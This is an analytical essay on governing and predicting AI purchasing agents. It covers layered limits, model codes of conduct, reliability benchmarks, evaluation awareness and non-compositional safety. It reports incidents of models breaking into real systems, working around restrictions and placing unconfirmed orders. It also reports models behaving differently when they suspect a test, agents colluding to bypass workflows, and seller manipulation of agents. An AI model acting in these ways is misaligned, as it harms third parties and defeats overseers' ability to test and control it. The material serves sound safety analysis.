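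The log should also show which permission each action relied on. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it. If Friday's order cited Monday's token, an arbitrator could see that the agent had used a permission the company no longer intended. The arbitrator would then only have to decide whether the marketplace should have checked, which can be specified in advance in the marketplace's terms.

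### Four places to enforce a limit

A limit can take effect in the model, in the software around it, in the service that the agent calls, or on the shared platform. These enforcement points differ in the information available at them and in how precisely they can apply a rule.

| Enforcement point | Limits it can apply exactly | Limits that depend on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Every rule in its instructions, from "act fairly" to "stay under $10,000" |
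| Surrounding software | Which tools and addresses the agent can use, how much it can spend, when it must ask a person | Whether a permitted action suits the task |
| Service the agent calls | Amounts, access to data and rate of calls, for its own service only | Whether the principal wanted this order |
| Shared platform | Identity, message format, payments and rate of calls, for all participants | Whether an offer is honest or a seller is acting fairly |

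A model can't apply even a numerical limit exactly, because it receives the number as text and produces more text in response. It will usually respect a budget, but a long negotiation or a manipulative message from a seller may lead it to overspend. Ordinary software compares 18,400 with 10,000 and gives the same answer every time. But of the four, only the model can apply an instruction such as "don't mislead the sellers" to much effect in a situation nobody foresaw.

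South and colleagues draw a related distinction between limits on resources and limits on tasks. Resources such as folders, web addresses and accounts can be listed, so conventional software can reliably enforce limits on them. Tasks are harder to list because one task, such as "draft a financial report", might involve hundreds of different operations, some of which are harmless in one report and improper in another. They therefore recommend using exact limits on resources as the foundation and adding instructions in ordinary language. Then, even if someone tricks the model, it can't reach an account that the software blocks.

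Writing exact rules is tedious, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft them. A user might ask for an agent to have access to one project's folders but not to any financial ones. The model turns this request into a formal policy that names each folder, and the user corrects and approves the policy before it takes effect. The request is then interpreted once, where a person can see the result, instead of each time the agent acts. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models translate requests into policies.

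People can also approve individual actions, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users who get too many requests grant them without reading them. An employee who has approved forty small orders may well approve a forty-first for $18,400 without checking it.

Some vague rules can be made partly exact. A marketplace that wants agents not to disrupt its service can limit each one to 60 requests a minute. This stops an agent from flooding the site, but not from reserving a seller's entire stock and cancelling the next day. The marketplace can add a rule about reservations once it has seen this happen. Each new rule closes one gap, but whether an agent's other behaviour counts as disruption is still a matter of judgement.

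Chan and colleagues compare changes to the agent itself with driver training, and systems outside the agent with traffic lights and roundabouts. Marketplaces need both, as roads do. For example, a marketplace's limits apply only on its own platform. A seller's agent could send a link and propose to finish the deal on another site, where the marketplace checks nothing. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape". The buyer can prevent it by having the agent's software connect only to a list of approved addresses, so that the agent can read a counterparty's link but can't open it unless its address is on the list.

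### Four parties, four sets of rules

Different parties control these enforcement points. The company that trained the model shapes its conduct, the deployer configures the surrounding software, and platforms and websites set terms for their visitors. These parties write their rules in different forms and rank conflicting rules differently.

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users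 direct the work within the limits set by both. "Developer" here means the firm that builds a product on the model, usually the deployer in our terms.

Some of the Spec's rules apply directly to agents. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and notes a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking an indirect route. The model should also check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection. The instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, so the user can explicitly override it. This change may make little practical difference, but side effects often fall on someone other than the user. If the purchasing agent's haggling ties up a seller's stock, it is odd that the buyer can waive the rule.

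Microsoft's draft code of conduct starts more narrowly, with the company's own models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on it in September. According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

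Under both documents, people should be able to stop a model, and the purchasing agent would not be allowed to split an order in two to get under its limit. OpenAI's order of precedence ranks the people whose instructions a model follows, whereas Microsoft's, as THE Journal describes it, ranks aims by which a model should give up first. When the instructions gave no answer, a model following OpenAI's document would try to work out what the buyer wanted, while Microsoft's draft puts more weight on stopping.

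Neither document covers a whole marketplace. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's code applies to the models it makes, but not to those it hosts for other companies. A buyer who rents another firm's model through Microsoft therefore doesn't get the code's protections. The seller can't see which model the buyer uses, so can't tell which code applies, if any.

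OpenAI's three levels also leave out the marketplace and the websites that an agent visits. If a site forbids automated purchases and the buyer has told its agent to buy there, the order of precedence doesn't directly settle what the model should do. Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms, which might include a site's rules, but that again calls for judgement.

Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an honour system, because nothing stops a program from ignoring the file. Some infrastructure companies have moved to blocking. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which according to the paper carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers unless a site explicitly allows them.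 A block is easy to apply, but it is crude if it treats an agent that buys two servers for a customer the same way as a program that copies the whole site.

Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. They propose a successor file, agents.txt, in which a site could set graduated rules, while each agent would declare who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. Sites could then slow agents down instead of shutting them out. This would suit our buyer, but without something like South and colleagues' signed tokens, a dishonest agent could gain access by making false declarations. Courts have to settle the separate dispute over whether a platform may legally exclude an agent that its customer has authorised.

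A purchasing agent may be subject to different rules from several organisations. Its model's developer may want it to check before doing something the buyer might regret, its deployer may have told it to make purchases of up to $10,000 without asking, the marketplace may require a person's approval above $5,000, and a seller's website may block automated visitors altogether. The deployer's rule would allow a $7,000 order, but the marketplace's rule would delay it until a person approved it. Conflicts between exact limits can be resolved by applying the strictest one, which happens automatically when each party enforces its own. This doesn't work for rules like "act fairly", because nobody can say which of two versions is stricter.

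### When models crossed the limits of their tests

A model's judgement can fail when it is the main remaining safeguard. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

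The separation between the test and the internet, an exact boundary, failed first. Containment then depended on the models' judgement, which also failed, as did the defences of the outside systems. OpenAI's new Model Spec, which applies to its own models and not to Claude, has a rule for this kind of situation. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or someone describes it as one. The rule seems sensible, but it would still depend on the model to apply it.

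In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Under Microsoft's draft code, models should not treat limits as obstacles to the task in this way. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, returning to a limit that software can apply exactly instead of relying on the model's judgement.

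One case also shows how weak attribution still is. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. But two months passed before the mistake was discovered and the police were told, a delay they called unacceptable. If the tip had included a signed agent identity, the police could have traced it to Anthropic the same day.

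These incidents happened in testing and internal use, and several involved tasks that encourage a model to break into things, so we can't infer from them how often a purchasing agent would overstep. Our buyer can't use Anthropic's remedy, because the agent needs a connection to do its job. The closest equivalent is to let the agent connect only to the marketplace.

### Limits for actions nobody has listed

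The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to work out how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions about how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. The tools it lists include a standard for creating and revoking identities across many systems at once, and another that can update permissions when something changes. Together, these two standards might have passed Wednesday's cut on to the purchasing agent.

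The proposed project starts with agents inside a single enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It would therefore help the buyer manage its own agent before it helped the seller decide whether to trust that agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them and still takes comments on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

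The hardest question Booth and colleagues ask is how to apply "least privilege", the security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs, to an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable when it goes into use. An engineer can list every file a payroll program will open. The purchasing agent might need something nobody thought of, such as a customs form, a currency conversion or a message to a freight firm, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess what it will do. If the permissions are too tight, the agent will fail at ordinary tasks or, like Claude in some of the October cases, look for a way around the limits. If they are too loose, they no longer protect anyone.

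## Why one agent's behaviour is hard to predict

To set those permissions, the buyer's company needs some idea of what its purchasing agent will do. The sellers and the marketplace need one too, and they know less about the agent. The difficulty depends on what they try to predict. They can estimate the agent's average success over many orders fairly easily, but its next move in a particular negotiation may be nearly impossible to predict.

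### Averages, spread and the next action

Suppose the purchasing agent gets 90% of its orders right. It might fail on every order that needs a customs form and handle all the others correctly, or it might fail on a tenth of its orders at random. In the first case the company can keep customs orders away from the agent, but in the second it has to check every order or accept some losses. The two cases differ in the spread of the agent's behaviour, meaning how much its conduct varies when it gets the same task again.

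An agent's average success rate does not show how much its reliability varies between tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) recounts an older result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 60% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 25% when it had to pass eight times in a row. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them eight times in a row (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). So it was probably close to certain to pass some tasks and erratic on others, and the 60% figure does not identify which.

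Predicting an agent's next action means saying what it will do in a specific situation, such as when a seller writes that the price goes up at noon. An agent that performs well on average can still take a bad action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several agents that their makers had judged capable, including OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and an agent from the coding company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

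The buyer's company can decide whether to use an agent based mainly on its average success and its spread. The marketplace handles thousands of orders, so it can also use averages to set fees and set aside money for refunds. It still needs to know the spread, because a popular agent that always fails on the same kind of order will cause the same problem for many customers at once. A seller with a single $18,400 order is in the worst position, because it needs to know whether this agent will go through with this deal, and an average over other people's orders is little help. The seller needs either a prediction of the agent's next action or something that makes the prediction unnecessary, such as an order that binds the buyer whatever the agent does later.

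### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every possible next token, the scores become probabilities, and software called a decoder picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z* has a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). If an agent's reply to an offer will begin with either "accept", which scores 2.0, or "counter", which scores 1.5, the agent accepts 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token.

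A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change an action, which affects what the agent observes and so the input to its next step. If a buying agent makes a counter-offer and the seller withdraws, the rest of the run has little in common with one in which the agent accepted the original offer. The chance of a deviation also grows with the number of steps. An agent with a 1% chance of leaving its usual path at each of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of leaving it at least once.

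Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make commercial services repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports 80 different answers from a model given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

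The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny and can change which token the model outputs only when two tokens have nearly the same score. Whether the purchasing agent accepts an offer might therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same server.

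*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also change the answers, and that the effect is worse in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. Engineers can remove much of this variation. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, although in a separate speed test this version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix, which can also make runs above temperature zero repeatable. But services don't always accept this slowdown, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still described batching as a cause of different answers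 at temperature zero.

A perfectly repeatable agent always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still be hard to predict because real negotiations almost never repeat the same input. The buyer could replay Friday's order to find out what went wrong, which is useful in a dispute, but the replay wouldn't show what the agent will do on Monday with a different seller.

The wording of instructions varies a lot. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents reworded versions of the same task and found that many did noticeably worse on some of them. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". A single sentence can matter a great deal, as in the shared-memory experiment described earlier. Changes to tools and data formats did much less harm, and most models still worked when the researchers renamed a tool's inputs, changed date formats or simulated tool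 failures. Ordinary software usually breaks when a field is renamed, but the wording of instructions doesn't affect it because it doesn't receive them.

Hydari and Iqbal also point to changes that nobody can remove by fixing the decoder:

- Memory changes what the model reads. If the purchasing agent has a note about a late delivery from one seller, it may write to the other seller first, although the employee gave it the same instructions as last time.
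- The company that runs the model may replace it with a new version, or change how it serves the old one, and the agent's deployer may not notice.
- Websites, databases and other agents return different things at different times.

Input from other agents differs most from ordinary noise because a counterparty chooses it. Agents tend to favour the first offer, as they did in Microsoft's simulated market, so a seller who knows this has a reason to answer fast. The seller can also try many phrasings and keep the one that works best. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they leave tasks with long-term memory and multi-agent settings to future research, so their results don't cover much of what happens in a marketplace.

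### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Rabanser's team then computed twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

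| Group | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Compares success and failure across the runs of a task |
| | Action mix | Compares how often each type of action occurs |
| | Action order | Compares the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Measures how much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
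| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Compares stated confidence with the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
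| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did |

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the spread described above. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the mean over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has *p* = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Success in all five runs scores 1, and so does failure in all five, because the score measures how consistent the outcomes are, not how good they are.

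The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs therefore scores only 0.36, though most people would call it fairly reliable. With only five runs per task, an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2 over many tasks, not 0, because it would sometimes get four or five results the same by luck.

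Two agents with 60% accuracy can get very different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while the score of an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task approaches 0.04 as the number of runs grows. An airline could safely use the first agent for refund requests once it knew which requests to withhold from it. The second agent could give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

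Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

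Other measures clearly improved. Recent models, Anthropic's in particular, were better calibrated: when they gave an 80% chance of having succeeded, they had succeeded about 80% of the time. They also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

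Even a well-calibrated agent may not help a seller identify which orders will fail. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its orders and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the orders it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates the two. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

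The study has important limits. It used one software set-up for each set of tasks, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. In tests run at temperature zero, the agents may have looked more consistent than they would in normal use. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the finding about consistency is based on two years of models from three companies, so one more generation is unlikely to have removed the problem.

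### Running the same task ten times

Two other studies from 2026 looked more closely at what varies. Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question required searching through several documents. The average number of different action sequences in ten runs of the same question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

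Models were less accurate on questions where their paths varied more. When a model took at most two different paths on a question, its answers were right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more. Part of the gap exists because hard questions produce both more variation and more errors. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link remained for three of the four models but disappeared for Claude, which was consistently right on most questions.

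Disagreement between runs was also a better warning sign than the agent's stated confidence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55 at detecting wrong answers, and disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74. A buyer could therefore have the agent plan an order three times and place it only if all three plans agree. In Mehta's test, three of the models were right 87–88% of the time when their three runs agreed, compared with 74–82% for single runs, but they gave no answer to roughly four questions in ten. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly improved.

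However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that they are right. On 5.5–10% of the questions, the models followed much the same path each time and were wrong. The agent must also draft the plans without carrying them out, or it will buy the servers three times. Finally, Mehta's analysis assumes that the runs are independent, which isn't true if they share a database that earlier runs have changed.

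*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used tasks more like a purchase. It tested six older models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or sending an email. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

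The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they entered into those tools, such as dates and search terms, matched less well, at 0.69. This match was lower for vague requests (0.52) than for clear ones (0.72). When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps, so a deployer can catch much of the variation early by checking those steps.

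Yagubyan found that differences in the sequence of tools were associated with failure, but differences in the details of the calls were not. Tasks with the most stable sequence succeeded 90% of the time, against 61% for the rest. This is reassuring for office work, where a search for "alice" finds the same person as a search for "Alice". It would be risky to assume the same about a marketplace, where calling `place_order` with an amount of 81400 instead of 18400 changes only the details. Most of the tasks also needed only a few calls, which left little room for the sequence to vary. This may explain why Rabanser and colleagues saw the sequence change more on longer tasks.

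Measuring an agent's behaviour precisely takes many runs. Mehta's formula guarantees only that ten runs of a task will estimate how often the agent gives its usual answer to within 43 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to five points would take more than 700 runs of the same task. Most published evaluations use far fewer. Mehta calculates that ranking these models on a single run of each question would put them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

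### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the marketplace wants to admit only agents that almost never fail badly. It runs the purchasing agent through *n* test orders and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

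With 95% confidence, 3,000 clean runs show only that the agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000 orders. The true rate could be zero or almost 1,000 failures per million. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to nearly 1,600 per million. Lowering it to one per million would take three million clean runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate this way. Aircraft engineers can't test for that long, so they also analyse the design, but nobody can yet analyse a language model in comparable detail.

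The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the test orders resemble real ones. Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If the marketplace builds 300 test orders and runs each ten times, it has 3,000 runs. But an agent that always gets a certain kind of order wrong will fail all ten runs of a given order or none of them. For failures of this sort, the marketplace has only 300 independent observations, and the bound is one in 100.

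The test results are even weaker evidence when conditions change. The bound applies only to the mix of instructions, model and sellers used in the 3,000 runs. If the model's developer releases an update, those runs describe the previous version. They are still some evidence about the new one, since the two are probably similar, but the formula doesn't show how much. The marketplace could repeat the test after every update, but that would be expensive and would miss updates it doesn't hear about.

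A dishonest seller causes a different problem. Suppose one negotiating message in 10,000 would trick the agent into paying double. Random testing will probably miss it, and honest sellers will rarely send it by accident. But a seller who finds this message can send it every time and make the agent overpay in nearly every deal with them. Random test orders can't guard against this, however many the marketplace runs, so it also needs people who try to make the agent fail.

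### When the model recognises a test

Test results are also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

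In some cases the suspicion does seem to affect behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

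Anthropic's own figures point the same way but are hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

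*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test changed the results little, but telling it what the test was for changed them a lot, and the correct purpose and a wrong one shifted them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so it may come less from models behaving well because they are being tested than from models misjudging what the test is for.

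For the marketplace, this is worse than a steady bias. If tests always made agents look 10% better than they are, the marketplace could subtract 10%. But there is no standard correction for errors that go in both directions and depend on the model and its guess about the test's purpose. Tests that look more like real orders should help, and so should records of the agent's behaviour in actual use, although by then a bad agent may already have done damage.

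Asking an agent what it would do isn't a reliable way to predict its behaviour. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often went ahead with the attack even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies. A seller who asks the purchasing agent whether it will honour the deal therefore can't rely on the answer.

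### What Rice's theorem rules out

If testing can't settle the matter, the marketplace could inspect the agent's code instead, but Rice's theorem limits what inspection can reveal. The theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. No general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless every program has the property or none does.

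No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever place an order above $20,000. If such a checker existed, we could use it to tell whether any program *Q* that places no orders ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs *Q* to the end and then orders $30,000 worth of servers. The new program would place this order only if *Q* finishes, so checking for the order would tell us whether *Q* finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

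This means that no certifier can offer a test that always gives the right verdict on the conduct of every company's agent. Engineers can still verify particular programs. For example, they can prove that a short payment filter never lets through an order above $20,000. They can also build checkers that sometimes return "don't know", or that accept only programs written in a restricted way, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program.

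Rice's theorem may not strictly apply to a typical agent. If the model is fixed, its input has a maximum length and the software stops it after a set number of steps, the number of cases is finite. One could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The purchasing agent reads thousands of tokens before it places an order. The theorem also has no bearing on estimates such as "this agent fails on about 2% of orders", which are often what a platform needs. Better research could reduce the practical difficulty, which comes from the size of agents and our poor understanding of how models work.

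### Whether better agents will be easier to predict

An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Even at a 99% success rate on every task, outcome consistency is (0.98)² ≈ 0.96, so agents can't become extremely accurate without also becoming consistent in their results. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks and that people keep giving them harder ones. Among models with the same accuracy, some fail on a fixed set of tasks that a company can avoid, and others fail unpredictably.

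The evidence so far partly supports this reply. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. More capable models have also become better calibrated and break fewer rules, but their consistency has improved less. Greater ability may also make tests less informative, if Fable 5.2's response to a single line about benchmarks is typical.

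An agent succeeds when it achieves what its owner wants. As a purchasing agent gets better at bargaining, its owner can count on a good price more often. The seller can be fairly sure that the agent will get a good deal but still have no idea what it will write next. The agent's individual moves may even become harder to foresee, since a skilled negotiator has more tactics to choose from. More capable agents will probably be easier for their owners to rely on, but this will help the other side less.

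### Limits in place of predictions

A second reply is that nobody needs to predict an agent if exact limits keep it from doing serious harm. This is a strong argument where software can apply the limit. If the marketplace refuses any order above $10,000, it doesn't matter whether the agent tried to spend more because of a rounding error, a misleading message or a model update. Unlike a failure rate, the cap holds in conditions that nobody tested.

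A cap also makes a failure rate more useful. Rabanser and colleagues treat risk as the probability of breaking a rule multiplied by the severity of the violation. If an agent fails on fewer than one in 1,000 test orders, and no order can cost more than $10,000, then failures should cost less than $10 per order on average. The marketplace could charge for this or ask deployers for a deposit. If the tests are misleading, the average could be higher, but the loss on any one order is still at most $10,000.

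But limits don't remove the need to predict. Somebody still has to choose the right cap, and a $10,000 cap is useless to a company whose servers cost $18,400. Much of the harm an agent could do is also within the limits. An agent stays within its budget if it pays $9,500 for the wrong machines, reserves stock and then doesn't buy it, or misleads a seller about a rival's price. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and a cap on the total doesn't prevent a $950 refund to a customer who was owed $95. The marketplace needs to know how often agents do these things to decide how often to check for them.

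The most effective limits stop an action before it becomes final or let someone undo it afterwards. A seller that receives payment before it ships doesn't have to predict whether the agent will pay, but it still can't tell whether the agent has ordered the wrong servers and the buyer will want to return them. Because a limit on each agent restricts only that agent, a hundred purchasing agents, each well within its own budget, could still empty a seller's warehouse in the same minute.

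## Why agents that pass their own tests can fail together

The hundred purchasing agents that together empty a warehouse could each have a clean test record, because none of them did anything wrong on its own. Some properties carry over from parts to the whole. For example, if no part of a machine contains lead, the machine contains no lead. A marketplace that tests agents one at a time treats safety as if it carried over in the same way.

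### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proved that a combination of safe agents is not always safe. The proof describes an agent by its capabilities, the things it can do, and uses rules for what those capabilities make possible together. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reached by starting from *A* and applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result.

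The counterexample needs three capabilities and one rule. Under the rule, someone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can bring about *f*, which is forbidden. An agent with only *u*₁ can't apply the rule, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and the agent is safe. So is an agent with only *u*₂. But cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the two agents together are unsafe.

In our marketplace, *f* could be a large payment to an unvetted company. The purchasing agent can spend up to $20,000, but only with companies on the buyer's list of approved suppliers. The freight agent can spend only $600, but it often needs a new carrier, so the buyer lets it add companies to the list. Tests would show that the purchasing agent never pays an unlisted company and that the freight agent never spends more than $600. Yet a fraudster could get onto the list by posing as a carrier, then sell the purchasing agent two non-existent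 servers for $18,400.

Two safe agents can be unsafe together when a rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one capability, cl(*A* ∪ *B*) would equal cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), and two safe agents would always make a safe pair.

Agents may also combine their abilities without a fraudster's help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes pairs of agents, running on recent models from four companies, that bypassed the intended workflow by doing each other favours, even though a safe way to complete the task was available. In a test of one agent alone, doing what a colleague asks would usually count as helpful.

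### What the proof covers

The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known similar results. Many companies don't let the employee who approves suppliers also pay them, for much the same reason. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to agents and work out what it would take to check a group of them.

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections to see how common joint requirements are. In 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. The structure in the counterexample is therefore common, but the tasks that have it are not necessarily unsafe. Booking a flight, for example, may require both a price and a visa check, and having both leads to nothing forbidden. In the first collection, a program inferred the requirements,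 and Spera has not yet measured its accuracy against independent labels.

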